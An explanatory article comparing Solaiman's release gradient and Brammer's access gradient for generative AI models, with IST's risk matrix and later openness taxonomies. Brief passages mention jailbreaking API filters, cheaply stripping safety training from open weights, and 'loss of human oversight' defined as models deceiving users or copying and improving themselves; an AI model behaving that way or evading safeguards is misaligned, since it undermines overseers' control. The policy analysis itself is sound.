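# Zoë Brammer's gradient of access and Irene Solaiman's gradient of release

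## Solaiman's gradient of release and its background

The release gradient and the access gradient both measure how far a developer opens an AI system to outsiders. Irene Solaiman, working at the AI company Hugging Face, set out the six-level release gradient in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Zoë Brammer drew on it for the seven-level access gradient in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published Brammer's gradient with risk ratings for each level.

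Solaiman wrote about generative systems, which produce text, images or other media, and treated them as a sub-type of foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Such a model consists of an architecture, which is its design, and weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has both, and the code to run them, can use the model without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behavior. The training code and the training data are separate items. An outsider who has them can search the data for the source of a bias or, with enough computing power, rebuild the model. Documentation ranges from a technical paper to a short sheet on a model's known limits.

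Developers also differ in how they let people use the model. With hosted use, a person types into a web page or chat program, and the model runs on the developer's servers. With an API (application programming interface), the model also stays on those servers, but the user's own software sends the requests, and the developer can add functions such as fine-tuning. A download puts a copy on the user's machine, and the developer can no longer monitor that copy or take it back.

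The terms "open" and "closed" came to AI from software, where they depend mostly on whether the source code is published. They fit AI models less well, because a developer can publish the weights but keep the data private, or give the weights only to university researchers. As Brammer points out, any combination of components can go to any subset of users. Meta called its LLaMA 2 model open source while setting special terms for the largest companies and forbidding users to train other models on it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in a law review, describe the policy debate as still trapped in this two-word vocabulary.

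### GPT-2 and staged release

How to release a model became a public dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. OpenAI had trained the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (in effect, weights), to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company published a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but expected that withholding the model would limit who did so at first and give the field some time for discussion.

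Opinion split at once over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. On the website fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release, which its author thought had received little careful input.

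In May OpenAI named its approach staged release, meaning the gradual release of a family of models over time, with pauses to study each one. GPT-2 came in four sizes. The 124-million-parameter model appeared in February, the 355-million model in May, the 774-million model in August and the full 1.5-billion model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained the logic of going by size. Bigger models tend to write more coherently, so what researchers learned from a small one could inform the decision about the next. (Solaiman was then at OpenAI and was the report's lead author.)

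During the pauses, OpenAI shared the larger models with four research partners, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest, and cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. But a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on writings from four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them. OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest model with about 95 percent accuracy, which the company considered too low for the tool to be used alone.

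OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but this finding offers limited reassurance because its staff mostly watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups are hard to observe. No abuse was visible during the nine-month delay, but that does not show whether the delay prevented abuse or there was little to prevent. The delay also depended on other people's restraint. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and chose not to publish the result, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to demonstrate that it could.

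According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), staged release allowed time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The report proposed using that time for independent audits. A neutral board would decide who received early access, so that auditors would not have to fear losing it after unflattering findings.

### Structured access

OpenAI's staged release ended with the model available for download. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) argued for an arrangement in which users need not ever hold a usable copy of the model's design. A model file is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard gives access to certain rooms of a building.

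This takes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose, and with which capabilities. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Developers need both because a user who has the weights can retrain the model to remove a safety feature.

Shevlane argues against simply choosing which pieces to publish, because no selection allows the good uses of technical knowledge while preventing the bad ones. The same knowledge serves both, and a recipient has either too little to use it or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so users either could not use it or found substitute code online and could use it fully. Published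 information also spreads beyond its first recipients, and its author cannot take it back.

For these reasons Shevlane preferred models that stay in the cloud. An early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. The company approved users, sorted applications into generally safe, disallowed and case-by-case, monitored use and could change the rules later. Some controls also work on downloaded copies. For example, a developer can train a model to perform well only with a secret key. But Shevlane called controlling local copies an uphill struggle. He classed GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing prevented users from modifying them.

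An obvious objection is that all this leaves a few companies in charge. Shevlane replied that governments or civil society bodies could set the terms of access, and that publishing a model does not distribute power as defenders of open release suppose. Each user can do as they like with the technology but has no say over what others do with it. Shevlane compared this to handcuffs, which could be made widely available without spreading the power to make arrests. This is a good answer to the idea that open release equalizes power by itself, but a weaker answer to the worry about companies, because the outside oversight that would restrain them was only a proposal.

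### Solaiman's components and levels

By early 2023, developers were using several release methods but had no common way to compare them. Solaiman first sorted what developers can release into three overlapping groups. Access to the model itself covers the weights and the ability to query, adapt or examine the model. Components for risk analysis help outsiders work out why the model behaves as it does: the training and fine-tuning data, evaluation results, and information about the people involved in adapting it, including crowdworkers. Components for replication include the technical paper, the training code, and settings and measurements from the training run. Solaiman grouped each item by its most obvious use, so the original training data are in the risk-analysis group even though exact replication also requires them. She considered the replication components a high misuse risk because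 people can adapt them for harmful purposes.

The levels mostly depend on access to the model itself. Other components matter mainly at the open end, where they distinguish a fully open system from a downloadable one.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No component; sometimes an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher (text), Google's Imagen (images) |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
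| Hosted | Simple use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model, with some other components withheld | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

At the closed end, the public may see only samples the developer has picked, and in the extreme case does not know the system exists. The staged level describes timing, while the neighboring levels describe what a user can do. GPT-2's release was staged, for example, but users could download a model at every stage. A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

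An API gives researchers more to work with than a hosted page, sometimes more than the developer intends. EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models, used its evaluation software to work out the sizes of GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. Being able to download a model does not always mean being able to use it, because ordinary computers cannot run the largest models. This gap between availability and usable access later became the main subject of *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025).

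Solaiman applied the label "fully open" somewhat loosely, requiring only a basic level of accessibility and documentation across all components. EleutherAI qualified with GPT-J and a published dataset, the Pile. So did BLOOM, a multilingual language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open under the name BigScience. BLOOM qualified because the definition concerns which components people can obtain. Its license forbids certain uses, so it would not meet a definition that required people to be free to use the components however they like.

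A developer who hosts a model, offers an API or publishes a download must also decide whether to gate access, admitting only selected people, or to admit everyone. Only the fully open level rules out gating by definition. Gating works fairly well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can revoke access. It is unreliable for downloads, because approved users can pass the weights to colleagues and the developer cannot monitor them all. Solaiman still counted gating as a useful barrier. Within weeks of the paper's publication, Meta offered the first LLaMA model to researchers case by case. Brammer records that the weights were online one week after Meta began taking requests.

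### What a developer has to weigh

Solaiman listed six considerations for choosing among the levels, including concentration of power. Few organizations have the data, computing power and commercial reach to build these systems. If they keep the systems closed, they also decide the direction of the field, mostly from Western countries, though people use the products everywhere. This concentration is a clearer reason not to close systems than to open them. Opening a system should help, but Solaiman noted that a company can steer outside contributions toward its own interests. *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* goes further and finds that openness alone does not change the concentration of power.

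Unequal performance and social harm have related causes. A system shaped by few perspectives is more likely to work badly for some groups, and greater scale can amplify its biases. Misuse, such as faked images and disinformation, is a reason to restrict access, although a system that only answers queries is still vulnerable to some attacks. Auditability concerns who can inspect a system and how much access they need. Publication does not guarantee scrutiny, because few tools exist for analyzing such large datasets.

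Accountability is the least settled of the six considerations. Solaiman thought it unclear who should be held responsible when a system harms someone, and expected wider release to make harm more likely because the system would reach more people. The last consideration is the value judgments in any limit on access. A filter may be unable to tell sexual content from nudity, and cultures differ on whether either is unsafe. Stable Diffusion's filter mostly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through, which implies a judgment that sexual images are worse.

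These considerations lead to the paper's central claim that as systems become more open, audits and community research get easier and risks get harder to control. The claim is strongest when both effects are traced to the same cause, which is access to the model without the developer's supervision. Independent researchers want that access, and so do people who want to remove the model's content filter. Rate limits and user accounts work only while the model stays on a server. Licenses that forbid harmful uses can accompany a download, but the owner cannot see most violations. Making a system more closed restores control but reduces outside scrutiny. When Meta released a public demonstration of its Galactica language model in 2022, users identified risks such as disinformation so quickly that the company withdrew it within three days. On this view, no level of release avoids the tradeoff,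 so a developer has to choose between more control and more outside scrutiny.

The trade-off may not be quite so strict. Shevlane suggested that outside researchers could send a testing tool to the developer, who would run it on the private model and return the results. If that worked well, a system could become easier to audit without becoming harder to control, and part of the trade-off would be due to the limits of existing interfaces. In 2022, the better interfaces he proposed were still largely at the planning stage.

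### The record from 2018 to 2022

Solaiman's evidence is a set of timelines that sort prominent systems announced between 2018 and 2022 by their original release method. The timelines cover base models but not later fine-tuned or updated versions, and Solaiman did not present them as exhaustive. Developers closed or limited language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters generally stayed toward the open end of the gradient, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Across text, images and other media, the number of systems developed and closed rose sharply after 2021. Google and DeepMind had the most closed systems, and OpenAI was the company that most often restricted access without fully closing a system. The most open systems came mainly from smaller organizations founded on openness.

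The pattern has two plausible causes that the timelines do not separate. Developers of powerful models may have had more risks to consider, or large companies may have been the ones able to build such models and keep them in-house. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, suggests that size did not determine how a model was released and that the kind of organization mattered a good deal. The timelines also class systems by their original release method, so they do not reflect later changes. GPT-2 remains "staged" though anyone has been able to download it since November 2019, and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 remains "hosted" though it gained an API seven months after its announcement. Meta's release of LLaMA 2 soon showed that the trend was not a fixed rule.

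The timelines record what developers did but not what users did next, so they cannot show that open models led to more misuse than closed ones, or that closing a model prevented any. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), an issue brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), identified the relevant measure as the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models or existing technology. To estimate it, a researcher would need to know how people had misused each system and what the same people could have done with a web search or a rival's chatbot.

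## Brammer's gradient of access and its risk ratings

Solaiman's timelines do not show whether wider access leads to more harm. Brammer took up that question by asking experts to judge how each level of access to a foundation model and its components affects the risk to individuals, groups and society. The reliability of the resulting matrix depends on how the experts arrived at their ratings.

### How IST made the report

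IST worked on the study for about six months in 2023. Its staff did research, interviewed experts and sent a survey to people at leading AI labs, think tanks, governments and academic institutions. They also held closed-door meetings with a working group of AI developers, researchers and practitioners, who debated and revised the matrix over many rounds. In *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024), IST described these meetings as informal and the conclusions as preliminary, and invited feedback on the matrix.

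IST published no figures from the survey. The report does not include the questions, the answers or the number of respondents, so readers cannot tell how widely the experts agreed. The report names fifteen contributors and thanks others it could not name. Brammer notes that working group members and outside reviewers did not necessarily endorse everything in the report.

Brammer based some ratings on the working group's collective opinion because research was missing, and she marked where she did so. She calls the row on loss of human oversight the group's "best estimate" because no known study had found such an outcome. The row on unexpected capabilities draws on a small amount of research and the group's consensus.

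IST also did not define the ratings in terms of probability or damage. They run from "relatively low" to "relatively high," so readers can compare two levels of access for the same risk, but cannot conclude that a high risk of bias is as serious as a high risk of malicious use.

### Seven levels of access

The access gradient draws on Solaiman's scale and on work by Shevlane and by Percy Liang's team at Stanford. Each level describes what people outside the developer can access, which also determines what the developer can still control.

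| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Everything, sometimes including who has access inside the organization |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical paper about the model | The model, but not how readers use the paper |
| 2. Query API | The model's outputs | Filters, usage limits and the power to revoke access |
| 3. Modular API | Outputs, plus information about inputs, training methods or selected components | The same, with logs of use and a block on fine-tuning |
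| 4. Gated download | A copy of the model and some components, after applying or registering | Terms of use and some knowledge of who has a copy |
| 5. Non-gated download | A copy of the model and some components, for anyone | Little beyond a count of downloads |
| 6. Fully open | Every component | Nothing, and the developer cannot take the release back |

A paper counts as a form of access because it can make a model easier to reproduce. It may describe the training process, the best settings or the code that prepared the data. A paper is most useful to readers who have the skill to use this information but could not have worked it out themselves. Brammer uses the term "counterfactual possession" for the possibility that people could have obtained the same knowledge legitimately elsewhere.

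With query API access, the user sees the model's outputs but gets no direct information about how it produced them. Modular API access lets a researcher examine parts of the system while the developer watches. The researcher probably could not produce a fine-tuned version of the model, but might infer enough about its components to make reverse engineering easier.

At the download levels, hardware still limits who can run the largest models, but Brammer expected this barrier to weaken. Labs were already releasing small, powerful models, and distillation can transfer much of what a large model has learned to a smaller one. Gating gives the developer some idea of who is downloading the model and a chance to set terms, though Brammer thought it would do little to prevent leaks or misuse.

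### Six kinds of risk

In a race to the bottom, labs neglect safety, security or ethics to release models before their rivals. Malicious use covers fraud, election disinformation, surveillance of dissidents, attacks on critical infrastructure and conflict between states. Capability overhang means a model has abilities its developers did not foresee. Someone may discover these long after release by prompting the model in a new way or fine-tuning it. Brammer considered the consequences highly speculative, since nobody can assess an ability before discovering it.

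Compliance failure occurs when developers or users ignore the laws, technical safeguards and terms of use meant to govern a model. Brammer calls the loss of human oversight "taking the human out of the loop". It covers cases where a model acts without a person checking its decisions, deceives users without being told to, or copies or improves itself. The last category is reinforcing bias, in which a model with skewed training data or a flawed design entrenches existing prejudice and economic inequality.

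Brammer also sorted the risks by where they start. Upstream risk comes from the model and the developer's choices in designing and training it, while downstream risk comes from what users do with the model. Because developers usually have more money and expertise than users, upstream risk tends to build up when developers fail to act. Downstream risk requires a user to do something, such as fine-tune a model for fraud. Knowing where a risk starts helps a policymaker decide whom a rule should target.

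Some risks do not fit this division well. Brammer classed capability overhang as upstream, although its high rating for open models depends largely on users altering them. IST's follow-up report, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), listed loss of human oversight as downstream, whereas Brammer had classed it as both upstream and downstream. Kangeter acknowledged that the upstream-downstream division, like the one between "open" and "closed," is reductive, but working group members found it useful for explaining the subject to policymakers.

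### The risk matrix

| Risk | Source | 0: Closed | 1: Paper | 2: Query API | 3: Modular API | 4: Gated download | 5: Non-gated download | 6: Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Upstream | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Downstream | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Upstream | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
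| Compliance failure | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Loss of human oversight | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Upstream | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The malicious-use ratings depend on how hard it is to use a model for harm. At levels 0 and 1, an attacker would have to build a model or reverse-engineer one, which takes great resources and expertise. A query API removes that obstacle but leaves the developer's filters in place, which an attacker may try to bypass with cleverly worded requests (jailbreaking). Modular access gives the attacker more information to work with. The rating rises again at the download levels because an attacker who has the model can alter it directly. Gating makes users easier to trace but does not stop them from misusing the model, so Brammer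 gave levels 4 and 5 the same rating.

For the fully open level, level 6, Brammer cites a 2023 finding that researchers could cheaply remove the safety training from a model with published weights. This is good evidence that safety training offers little protection once the weights are public. It is weaker support for rating level 6 as riskier than level 5, because anyone who can download the weights at level 5 can also remove the safety training.

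Later assessments support the general direction of this row but add conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, but notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the largest models are mainly a concern when well-resourced groups have them, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power. Two models at the same level of access can therefore pose quite different risks. Brammer's ratings concern what attackers could do, and she had no counts of actual misuse at each level. She also does not return in this row to the question of counterfactual possession, which she raised about papers.

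Bias follows a different pattern because wider access helps outsiders find and report it but can also expose more people to biased output. Fully closed models get a medium-high rating because nobody outside can inspect them and their biases may pass into products the developer builds on them. The rating falls to low when the developer publishes a paper about the model, assuming the paper honestly discloses the likely causes of bias. It rises to high with a query API because a service such as ChatGPT reaches millions of people. Modular access attracts a smaller, more expert group of users, who are less likely to trust a biased answer and may alert the developer.

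Brammer rated downloadable models medium for bias. Running a model locally takes resources, so Brammer expected fewer people to use one, and those who did could examine it more closely. But if the developer corrects a bias in a new version, some users will keep the old one. Fully open models are the easiest to inspect, but the developer cannot identify the people still running a biased version. Brammer judged that this largely cancels the benefit of transparency and also rated these models medium.

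The bias ratings depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that publishing a paper does much to reduce bias, even though a paper does not change the model and outsiders cannot correct it. The other is that API models have large audiences and downloadable models have small ones. That described ChatGPT reasonably well in 2023, but an API can have few customers, and someone who never downloads a model may still use an app that runs on it. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications run on a few open models, the models' biases spread to all of them. This would justify rating a popular downloadable model above medium, especially since its developer cannot make everyone install a correction.

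### What the ratings imply

As access grows, the ratings for malicious use, compliance failure and loss of human oversight never fall, but the ratings for the other three risks do. The race-to-the-bottom rating falls from medium for a paper to low for a query API, because rival labs may learn more about how a model works from a paper than from the model's outputs. The capability overhang rating falls from low-medium to low at the same point. The bias rating falls three times and is lower for a fully open model than for a fully closed one.

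The executive summary is less precise. Brammer lists capability overhang there among four risks that "all increase" as access increases, which is true from one end of the scale to the other but not at every step. She treats the other two rows separately, limiting the claim about a race to the bottom to the highest levels of access and describing bias as fluctuating. The general conclusion that more access means more potential for harm fairly describes most of the matrix, but it shouldn't be used as a rule for choosing between neighboring levels. Kangeter restated it with the words "in general."

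Brammer rated the risk of capability overhang lower for an API than for a paper because the developer can watch what API users do and cut them off, but cannot control what readers do with a paper. An API with many users might have been expected to get the higher rating, since the working group thought that third parties make most discoveries of unexpected abilities by examining or using models after release. The row therefore mostly measures whether the developer would notice a new ability in time and be able to respond.

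On the scale from 0 to 6, the ratings change most broadly between levels 3 and 4, when a copy of the model leaves the developer's servers. Five of the six risks rise there, capability overhang by three grades, while bias falls by one. Removing gating makes a smaller difference, raising three risks by one grade each and leaving the others unchanged. For a developer who accepts these ratings, deciding whether to allow downloads therefore matters more than deciding whether to require registration first.

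The largest single change in the matrix is in the bias row, where the risk rises from low for a paper to high for a query API. The increase comes from letting the public use the model, without releasing any components. By these ratings, a developer moving from level 1 to level 2 would reduce two risks and increase two others. Brammer does not weight the six categories, so readers cannot tell from the matrix whether that move makes the model more dangerous overall.

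Some rows also deserve more confidence than others. The race-to-the-bottom ratings assume a winner-takes-all market, in which the most widely adopted model gains profits at its competitors' expense. Brammer acknowledged that such races are hard to predict and gave no ratings for a market that several companies share. The ratings for loss of human oversight have the least evidence. The reasoning is plausible, since a user with a copy of a model can remove the safeguards a responsible developer built in. But Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their 2026 list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. They said they would add it if such evidence appeared, and its absence does not refute Brammer's ratings. Still, this row began as a best estimate, and three years later it looks too confident to say that the risk rises from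 low to high as access increases.

### The case for controlled access

Brammer's best argument, which does not depend on the exact ratings, is that a developer who starts with an API can publish the weights later but cannot recall every copy once they are published. Keeping control is most valuable when people know little about what a model can do. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023), Jeffrey Ladish, a member of the working group, said that nobody knew what models would be capable of a year later or how dangerous they would be.

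The claim that releases are irreversible has held up well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a hosting site can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can still find a saved copy. The report also notes that a company hosting a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model must rely on users to adopt it. Irreversibility matters less when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, and the benefits of releasing its weights may then outweigh the added risk.

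Enforcement also weakens, because the developer cannot supervise copies on other people's machines. Brammer expected this to weaken regulation too, because laws usually address developers, and the people running the copies may be elsewhere. Any attempt to restrict access would also have to deal with models from other countries, such as Falcon 40B, which a government research council in Abu Dhabi had released openly.

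Brammer accepted that openness brings real benefits, above all independent scrutiny and more competition. But she thought developers could provide many of these benefits through gating, rate limits and structured access, a term she used for gradually opening more parts of a model. (Shevlane used the term more broadly and did not require the model to become more open over time.) Governments could also make developers and users liable for harm. In her view, the benefits of openness mostly require sustained work by users, labs and regulators, whereas one person or a small group can sometimes cause harm with few new resources.

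This part of the argument is weaker. The harm won't necessarily be larger just because it takes less effort than the benefit. Some benefits are also hard to provide through an API. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights, and that some organizations need to run models on their own premises to protect sensitive data. A gated download could meet both needs, but Brammer doubted that gating would stop leaks. Controlled access can probably preserve much of the benefit of openness, though she did not show how much.

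### What the matrix leaves out

Brammer called the access gradient "necessarily reductive." It leaves out the timing of a release and any limit on distribution other than gating. A model far ahead of its rivals therefore gets the same ratings as one they overtook long ago, if both are offered with the same kind of access. The matrix also leaves out benefits, which she discussed separately because the project aimed to reduce harm. A developer can use the matrix to see what might go wrong at each level, but not to determine which level is best.

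The third omission is the balance between attack and defense in cybersecurity. People who defend networks can use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so a model that helps attackers may help defenders as much or more. Brammer left this subject to a separate IST project. Drawing on published research, surveys and interviews, Tang, Saade and Kelly concluded in *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2024) that AI gave defenders a significant near-term advantage at the time, especially those who knew their own systems well and adopted it early. Their conclusion was about AI in general, so it remained unclear how the balance changes with the level of access.

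## How the two scales and later taxonomies classify models

Brammer calls Solaiman's paper "foundational" and cites a Twitter post welcoming Meta's release of the OPT language models as the source for Percy Liang's contribution. Brammer's examples also follow Solaiman's. Both use Gopher and Imagen to illustrate the closed end, OPT-175B for downloads and BLOOM for full openness, but their levels match less closely.

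| Release gradient | Access gradient | What Brammer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | 0. Fully closed | Nothing |
| No level | 1. Paper publication | Made a level of what Solaiman treated as a component |
| Gradual or staged | No level | Dropped it |
| Hosted | 2. Query API | Merged web pages and chat programs with basic APIs |
| Cloud or API | 2. Query API and 3. Modular API | Split it by how much users learn about the model |
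| Downloadable | 4. Gated download and 5. Non-gated download | Split it by whether users must apply or register |
| Fully open | 6. Fully open | Nothing |

The paper level allows Brammer to rate a risk that exists before any outsider can use the model. But a paper and an API provide different things, and a developer can release either or both, while the scale has only one number for the result. This helps explain why two of the risk ratings drop from level 1 to level 2, since a person with query access does not necessarily have a detailed paper. Solaiman avoided the problem by treating a paper as something that can accompany any level.

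Merging hosted use with basic APIs makes sense when classifying models by what the developer controls. But it hides a difference in who can use the model, because a chat page requires no programming.

The access gradient splits API access, which gives outside researchers their own level. However, modular access excludes fine-tuning, so no level covers a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers.

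Solaiman treated gating as a separate choice, while Brammer made it a level, but only for downloads. Brammer's scale therefore distinguishes OPT-175B, which Meta gated, from weights that anyone can download, but it puts GPT-3 in 2020, when OpenAI approved its users, at the same level as an API open to anyone who signs up. Level 4, which covers gated downloads, is also broad, since it includes both models that require only a free account and models that require an application vetted by the developer.

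Without a level for staged release, every level describes what people can do at a given moment, which makes the levels easier to compare. However, the scale no longer records pauses. Two developers who publish the same weights, one after nine months of testing and the other on the day training ends, are both at level 5.

### Benefits and risks

Solaiman's gradient shows trade-offs in both more open and more closed release, while Brammer's matrix rates only risks. The OECD's later discussion paper for the G7, *Benefits of AI openness*, covers only benefits. It leaves the risks for future research, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

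Concentration of power comes first in Solaiman's list of considerations, and her abstract presents it as one side of the central tension in any release. Brammer's matrix has no row for it. The closest row is the race to the bottom, where Brammer treats rivals getting hold of a leading model's technology as a danger because it may push labs to cut corners. For Solaiman, the same event also spreads power. Both effects are plausible, but the matrix covers only the corner-cutting.

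In her conclusion, Brammer argues that structured access and similar controls could also prevent a monopoly. They may reduce misuse, but it is hard to see how they would prevent a monopoly when the developer still decides who gets access and on what terms, and a competitor that builds on a rival's API can lose access to it. Solaiman made much the same point ten months earlier, writing that a company that restricts access to its system still makes critical decisions that concentrate power. Regulation might do more, but Brammer mentions it there only as a way to impose liability.

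### Where four models fall

| Model | Release gradient | Access gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Gradual or staged | No level for the staging; level 5 by November 2019 |
| OPT-175B | Downloadable | Level 4 |
| BLOOM | Fully open | Level 6 |
| Mistral 7B | Newer than the scale; downloadable by its definitions | Level 6 according to Brammer; level 5 by her definitions |

GPT-2 and Mistral 7B are difficult to classify, partly because of mistakes in the IST report. Brammer gives "ChatGPT-2" as an example of query API access, but OpenAI never released a model by that name. Her footnote cites OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, a model that people could download. GPT-3 or ChatGPT would have been a better example of query API access.

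Brammer also lists GPT-2 under modular API access, as an example of structured access, a term she uses to mean gradual opening. Shevlane, her source for the term, did not count GPT-2 as structured access. Solaiman followed Shevlane's meaning and connected the term with APIs. Brammer's confusion of the two meanings affects her case for structured access, because a gradual release that ends in a public download, as GPT-2's did, leaves the developer with no lasting control. She also counts five versions of GPT-2, but OpenAI released four.

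Brammer lists Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, beside BLOOM as fully open (level 6), citing the company's launch announcement. Her definition of that level requires every component to be public, including the training data. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, describes Mistral 7B as an open-weight model with a permissive license. Such a license lets people use the weights with few restrictions but does not give them the data or training code, so by the OECD's description the model belongs at level 5. The difference matters because Brammer rated level 6 higher than level 5 for four of her six risks.

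The boundary of the download levels, 4 and 5, is also loose. Brammer gives the weights as an example of something a developer might withhold from a download, so a release of code alone can qualify. The OECD explains that outsiders with only the code would need to train an equivalent model themselves, and few have the computing power to do that for an advanced model. A code-only release is therefore closer to a technical paper than to the other releases at these levels.

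### What later taxonomies measure

Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* sorts schemes for describing openness into gradients such as Solaiman's, scores based on a list of criteria, and simple divisions into open and closed. The differences among gradients are just as important, because gradients do not all rank the same thing.

Stanford HAI's issue brief on open foundation models came out in the same month as Brammer's report and also adapts Solaiman's scale, using seven levels. It separates hosted use from API access and gives fine-tuning through an API its own level, with GPT-3.5 as the example. It also divides the open end of the scale by license. BLOOM, whose license forbids certain uses, is one level below EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, which has no such restrictions. Unlike moving from a chat page to an API to a download, changing the license doesn't affect what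 a user is able to do, and Stanford HAI points out that malicious users can ignore license terms.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, proposed counting components instead. According to the OECD, its Model Openness Framework lists 17 of them, from training code to evaluation results, and has three classes:

- **Class III** requires the architecture, the weights and basic documentation.
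- **Class II** adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model, plus key datasets.
- **Class I** adds the raw training data, a thorough research paper, log files and copies of the model saved during training.

Each component must also have an open license suited to its type. The framework helps people who want to reproduce or audit a model from its parts. It does not distinguish GPT-4, which anyone can query, from a model that only its developer can use, because neither has public weights.

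In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers (2026) published a non-binding typology that sorts models into four tiers by the components released and their licenses. The upper two tiers require the weights, the training code and the code to run the model, all under an open-source license. The top tier also requires the full training data, while the second allows a detailed description in place of any data that the developer cannot share. The lower two tiers require only the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source license for "Open Weights AI" and a restrictive one for "Weights Available AI."

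BLOOM's data and code are public, but its restrictive license would put it in the lowest tier, below Mistral 7B. The release gradient and the Stanford scale would both put BLOOM higher. The order of two models can thus reverse depending on whether a scale prioritizes components or legal freedom, so a claim that one model is "more open" than another is unclear unless it names the scale.

All these schemes assign each model a single position, but a company can give different people different access to the same model. It might give the weights to a government safety institute, fine-tuning through an API to trusted researchers, and a chat page to everyone else. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) propose that companies set out these decisions in a matrix of access types and user groups. A company would test what its model can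 do with each type of access, assess each group's skills and resources, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

Kembery and Reed considered existing decisions ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Their matrix would take far more work to fill in than Brammer's, and they acknowledged that predicting what malicious groups could do is very difficult. But the results would apply to a specific model and its users, whereas each of Brammer's ratings covers every model at the same level.

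The OECD has used these scales mainly to explain the subject. The OECD's *AI openness*, an article on its 2025 primer, describes openness as a spectrum on which a developer can open or restrict each component separately. The primer itself lists Solaiman's six levels in a box that calls for more research on such gradients. Elsewhere it contains the terms "gated" and "non-gated downloadable," which are also Brammer's. (Elizabeth Seger, who contributed to Brammer's report, drafted an earlier version of the primer, which may explain the overlap.)

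When the OECD counts models, it divides them only by whether their weights are public. Stanford HAI uses the same criterion to define an open foundation model. Sorting models into finer levels requires checking many components and licenses for each one, while it is fairly easy to verify that weights are public.

### Availability and practical access

According to the OECD, open-weight models made up about 55 percent of the foundation models that companies offered commercially through APIs in April 2025. Many open-weight models are therefore also available to people who never download them, though the figure doesn't measure how many people use them this way. For a customer who uses a model only through an API, one at Brammer's level 5 works much like one at level 2.

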